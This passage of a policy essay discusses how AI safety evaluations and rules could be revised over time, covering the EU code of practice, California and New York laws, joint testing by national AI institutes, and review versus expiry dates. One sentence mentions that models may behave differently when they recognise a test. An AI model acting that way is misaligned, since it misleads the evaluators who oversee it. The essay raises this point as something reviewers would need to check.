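In the EU code, signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and they promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators who follow certain rules. A clause on experimental tests could similarly protect developers that share their results.

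National AI institutes already run tests together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members come from nine countries and the EU. The network held joint exercises in November 2024 and February 2025, then a third on AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the third as building on the first two. Changes to the tests therefore tend to appear as new exercises, and readers have to compare the exercises to see what changed.

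AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network also finished its first guidance on best practice in July 2026. Members had discussed the subject in San Diego in December 2025, according to NIST (2026), the American standards agency. Seven months is very quick by ICH standards, though it helped that the guidance is not binding.

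The institutes also limited what they tried to settle. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) covers automated scoring with existing tests, but leaves out agents, human uplift studies and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Individual institutes published posts on unsettled questions separately, so governments are less likely to mistake an early opinion for a standard.

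Under the guidance, evaluators should keep numbered versions of their code and record the model, settings, prompts and scoring method. The changelog required by the EU code, in which developers explain how and why they changed their safety framework, is more useful to a later reader. The institutes could attach a similar changelog to each joint test with very little effort.

Regulators in different countries could also review the evidence together under confidentiality agreements. They would then be more likely to reach the same decisions, which would reduce the harm from the strictest-regulator effect. American state law allows some sharing. New York's office may send incident reports to "other governmental entities", while California's law lists the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies as recipients. Neither law names foreign regulators. In the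 EU, the experts who drafted the code's safety chapter urged the AI Office to work closely with other jurisdictions while protecting trade secrets.

Joint review has two drawbacks. Every extra copy of a sensitive report could leak, which is serious if the report describes how to get a model to help with a weapon. The reviewers may also talk each other into the same mistake. They could reduce that risk by writing down their opinions separately before they meet, as regulators did in the rat-study trial run, though even this wouldn't catch every mistake, as case 122 showed.

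### Short answers and fixed review dates

The EU's AI Office can clarify its code through short official answers, as ICH members did with their heart-rhythm guideline. It can issue guidance on its own, whereas a change to the text goes to the signatories, who choose whether to sign the new version.

For example, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for severe risks, without changing the code. It analyses the legal wording, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a detailed checklist.

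Short answers pile up until a company has to read several documents to learn one rule, as happened with E14. A checklist can also turn into a requirement. If AI companies tick every box because that feels safest, the Commission could see the same excessive caution that hospitals showed under E6.

Fixed review dates address a different risk, that nobody gets round to reopening a rule that works badly. The three main AI instruments all have such dates.

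| Instrument | Subject of the review | Timing | Who can change the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | The whole code | At least every two years | The AI Office leads the update, and each signatory decides whether to sign it |
| California SB 53 | Three definitions of which models and developers the law covers | Yearly, first report due by 1 January 2027 | The legislature |
| New York RAISE Act | Any part of the law | Yearly, starting on 1 January 2028 | The legislature, though the state's AI office can issue detailed rules |

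The EU interval matches what the drafting experts wanted. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included an appendix of advice on reviewing the code. When the final text came out in July 2025, the experts asked for regular updates, such as every two years. They thought these reviews could be less thorough than the original nine months of drafting. They also wanted emergency updates that could take effect immediately in very rare cases. The Commission has said it may propose a streamlined process, but it still plans to invite signatories to sign any new text, and a company may withdraw at any time. If some companies refused to sign, the AI Office might have to supervise two versions at once.

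California's review is more frequent but much narrower. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page shows that the department took public comments until June 2026 on who the law should cover. The department doesn't have to examine what developers test or report. State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists a report every January with no end date, but each report only advises the legislature, so a yearly review doesn't mean the law can change every year.

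California had considered a stronger mechanism in *SB 1047*, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, under which a state agency would have updated the definition of a covered model each year by regulation. BCLP's *From Veto to Victory* quotes a state-commissioned report from March 2025 that recommended thresholds be "flexible and readily updated to avoid ossification". New York came closer to this when it amended its law. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York's AI office has broad power to write rules, while California's agency does not. The New York office could, for example, require developers to submit more information after an incident.

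The AI Act's computing threshold shows why this power matters. The experts who drafted the EU code meant its strictest duties for a small number of companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures of capability and let developers quickly contest the presumption that a model above it is covered.

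An expiry date would put more pressure on governments than a review date, because an expiring rule lapses unless its supporters win agreement to keep it, whereas a rule under review stays in place if the review ends in disagreement. None of the three review clauses in the table makes a requirement lapse.

Letting requirements expire is risky because a deadlocked legislature could fail to renew a useful protection, and developers might stall until it lapsed. A safer version would make the duty to test permanent and let only the named method expire. Until regulators agreed on a new method, each developer would have to choose one and defend it.

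### Who drafts the test

Companies chose the compounds used to validate the new mouse tests. Regulators can avoid that kind of influence by not letting companies draft the tests they have to pass, as the EU did with the code's safety chapter.

Companies have a more prominent role in applying the code. The AI Office announced the signatory taskforce in February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2026), and most signatories joined (BABL AI, *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*). The AI Office chairs the taskforce, so companies don't control the outcome, but they are present when the office explains what a measure means.

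The next revision could involve a wider group. *Recital 116* of the AI Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, lets the AI Office invite all developers of general-purpose models to take part and consult civil society and independent experts where appropriate, though it doesn't guarantee the critics a place.

Independent drafting requires money and expertise. The people who know most about the newest models usually work for the companies that built them, and governments struggle to match their pay. The EU's drafting experts wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and they wanted a separate team to track where the technology was going because everyone at the office was too busy with urgent deadlines to do it. In November 2026 an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, asked for the capacity to verify developers' claims about their computing power and test results.

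New York will charge large developers a share of its AI office's running costs. This gives the office a budget without giving developers a vote on its rules, but an office that depends on a few companies for its income may be reluctant to upset them.

### An evaluation agreed in December 2026

Suppose several governments agree this month on a common test of whether models can carry out cyberattacks. If revising it took as long as it took drug regulators to revise their guideline on two-year rat studies, the new version would be ready in December 2036.

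How much this matters depends on how quickly the test becomes too easy. Suppose the best model gets 40% of the questions wrong in December 2026, and this share halves every year. After *t* years it is

40% × (½)ᵗ

Suppose also that 3% of the questions have mistakes in their answer keys, so the test stops working once a model's error rate falls to 3%. That would happen after about 3.7 years, in the autumn of 2030. Governments would then spend more than six years using a test that couldn't distinguish a dangerous model from a much more dangerous one.

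| December | Best model's wrong answers | What a yearly review could do |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | Keep the test |
| 2028 | 10% | Start running a replacement alongside it |
| 2029 | 5% | Switch to the replacement |
| 2030 | 2.5% | The old test no longer works |

The numbers are invented, and real tests may lose their usefulness faster or slower. The schedule also assumes that reviewers start replacing a test once wrong answers fall to 10%. A review every two years would only just work here. If the best model still got 11% wrong in December 2028, reviewers wouldn't start on a replacement until December 2030, when the old test would be close to useless.

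A yearly review would need several kinds of evidence. Recent models' scores would show how much higher models could still score on the test, and an independent check of the questions would show how many are faulty. Reviewers could look for leaked questions by comparing scores on the public set with scores on new, secret ones. They would also want to know whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. To compare the test with a replacement, they would need results from both tests on the same stored models.

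None of this shows whether either test predicts harm. To find out, reviewers would have to look at incidents, how people use the models after release, and slower studies with human volunteers. If a model passed one of the tests and later helped someone commit a serious cyberattack, that would be strong evidence against that test.

It is difficult to validate a replacement test within a year because there are so few advanced models. Suppose experts, using slower methods, identify 12 models with a dangerous ability, and the new test catches all of them. A test that misses 22% of such models would still catch all 12 about 5% of the time, since 0.78¹² ≈ 0.05. Models from the same company also tend to resemble each other, so these 12 may provide less evidence than 12 unrelated models would.

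Reviewers can therefore tell that a test no longer works much sooner than they can prove that its replacement is reliable. They could add the new test quickly and keep the old one for another year or two. Developers would have to run both, but this might take only days for automated tests. Human uplift studies probably need a longer cycle.

### Would easier revision mean weaker rules?

The main objection to making rules easy to revise is that this also makes them easy to weaken. Companies have the money and motive to seek lighter rules, while the people a rule protects may not know it is being revised. The ICH's bargain over the mouse study supports the objection, because the parties relaxed a long-standing requirement before anyone had validated the alternative. The objection is also reasonable for AI. In July 2026 the AI Office and the code's signatories discussed "marginal-risk" clauses,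 which let a developer proceed because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system. The office said that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

But governments have also weakened rules that were supposed to be hard to change. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's final law omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in the original proposal. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the EU amended its AI Act in 2026 and that the act will now take full effect in 2028. The original timetable for new systems ended in August 2027. These changes went through legislatures, so no review procedure for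 technical standards could have stopped them. A slow review procedure mostly hinders specialists who want to fix a test.

A slow process does help guard against small changes that nobody outside it notices. Governments could get most of that benefit by having separate rules for changing a method and for reducing protection. Regulators could replace a method through a short official answer if the new one caught at least as many known dangers. To reduce protection, they would have to publish the evidence, wait for outside comments and take a recorded vote. California and New York already make large developers publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to their safety frameworks, and regulators could accept the same duty for their own standards.

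Under this arrangement, companies would describe every relaxation as a mere change of method, and there often wouldn't be enough data to prove them wrong. With only 12 dangerous models to check it on, a worse test could easily look as good as the old one. The burden of proof should therefore fall on whoever wants to drop a test. Over time, this would leave developers with some tests they don't need, but an unnecessary automated test wastes much less than an unnecessary rat study.

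### Common minimum or common maximum

A common standard can set either a minimum or a maximum level of protection. A government that signs up to a minimum can still require more protection but not less, while a maximum allows it to require less but not more. Real requirements differ in kind as well as strictness, but the distinction still matters because it determines which changes a government can make without revising the common standard.

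Under a common minimum, one large market can raise the standard for developers that sell everywhere, but no authority can go below it without a joint decision. An outdated test that is part of the minimum is therefore hard to remove. Under a common maximum, each authority can relax its own rules, but if a new danger appears, none can require a new test until the others agree. The ICH works more like a fixed standard, since it discourages regulators from both adding and omitting requirements.

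California and New York treat their own incident-reporting rules as a minimum, and accept a federal rule only if it is substantially equivalent or stricter. The Trump administration has pushed for something closer to a maximum. DWT describes an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The administration has also called for federal law to override state laws on AI development.

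Developers have a fair argument for making the harmonised requirements a maximum. If 50 states each add one test, a company has to run all 50, even if most measure nearly the same thing. But AI capabilities change quickly and governments know little about which tests work, so it would be a mistake to stop any government from trying a new one. One compromise is to let an authority add a test for two years if it shares the results. The test would then expire unless another authority had adopted it or the first had published reasons to keep it.

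### When durability is worth its price

Some requirements should be hard to change. Basic duties, such as reporting serious incidents, keeping records and giving outside evaluators access, don't depend much on what the newest model can do. They are also the duties that companies have most reason to attack after an embarrassing incident. Governments would lose little flexibility by writing these duties into law, and doing so would give the duties some protection from short-term political pressure.

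Regulators also need stable definitions to measure trends. If they want to know whether incidents became more common between 2027 and 2032, they have to count the same thing throughout. When they need a new definition, they can use it alongside the old one for a year or two and publish both counts.

Keeping a requirement unchanged for longer also makes sense when a company has to spend heavily before it can comply. A developer may need years to build a data centre that can resist a foreign intelligence service, and it will put off the work if it expects the security standard to change halfway through. Governments could keep the goal the same for five years or more while letting developers choose newer ways to reach it.

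The case for durability is much weaker for test questions, pass marks and computing thresholds. These go out of date quickly, so a government that made them hard to change would mostly be preserving mistakes. When they do change, an evaluator can usually rerun an automated test on stored models to connect the old results with the new ones.
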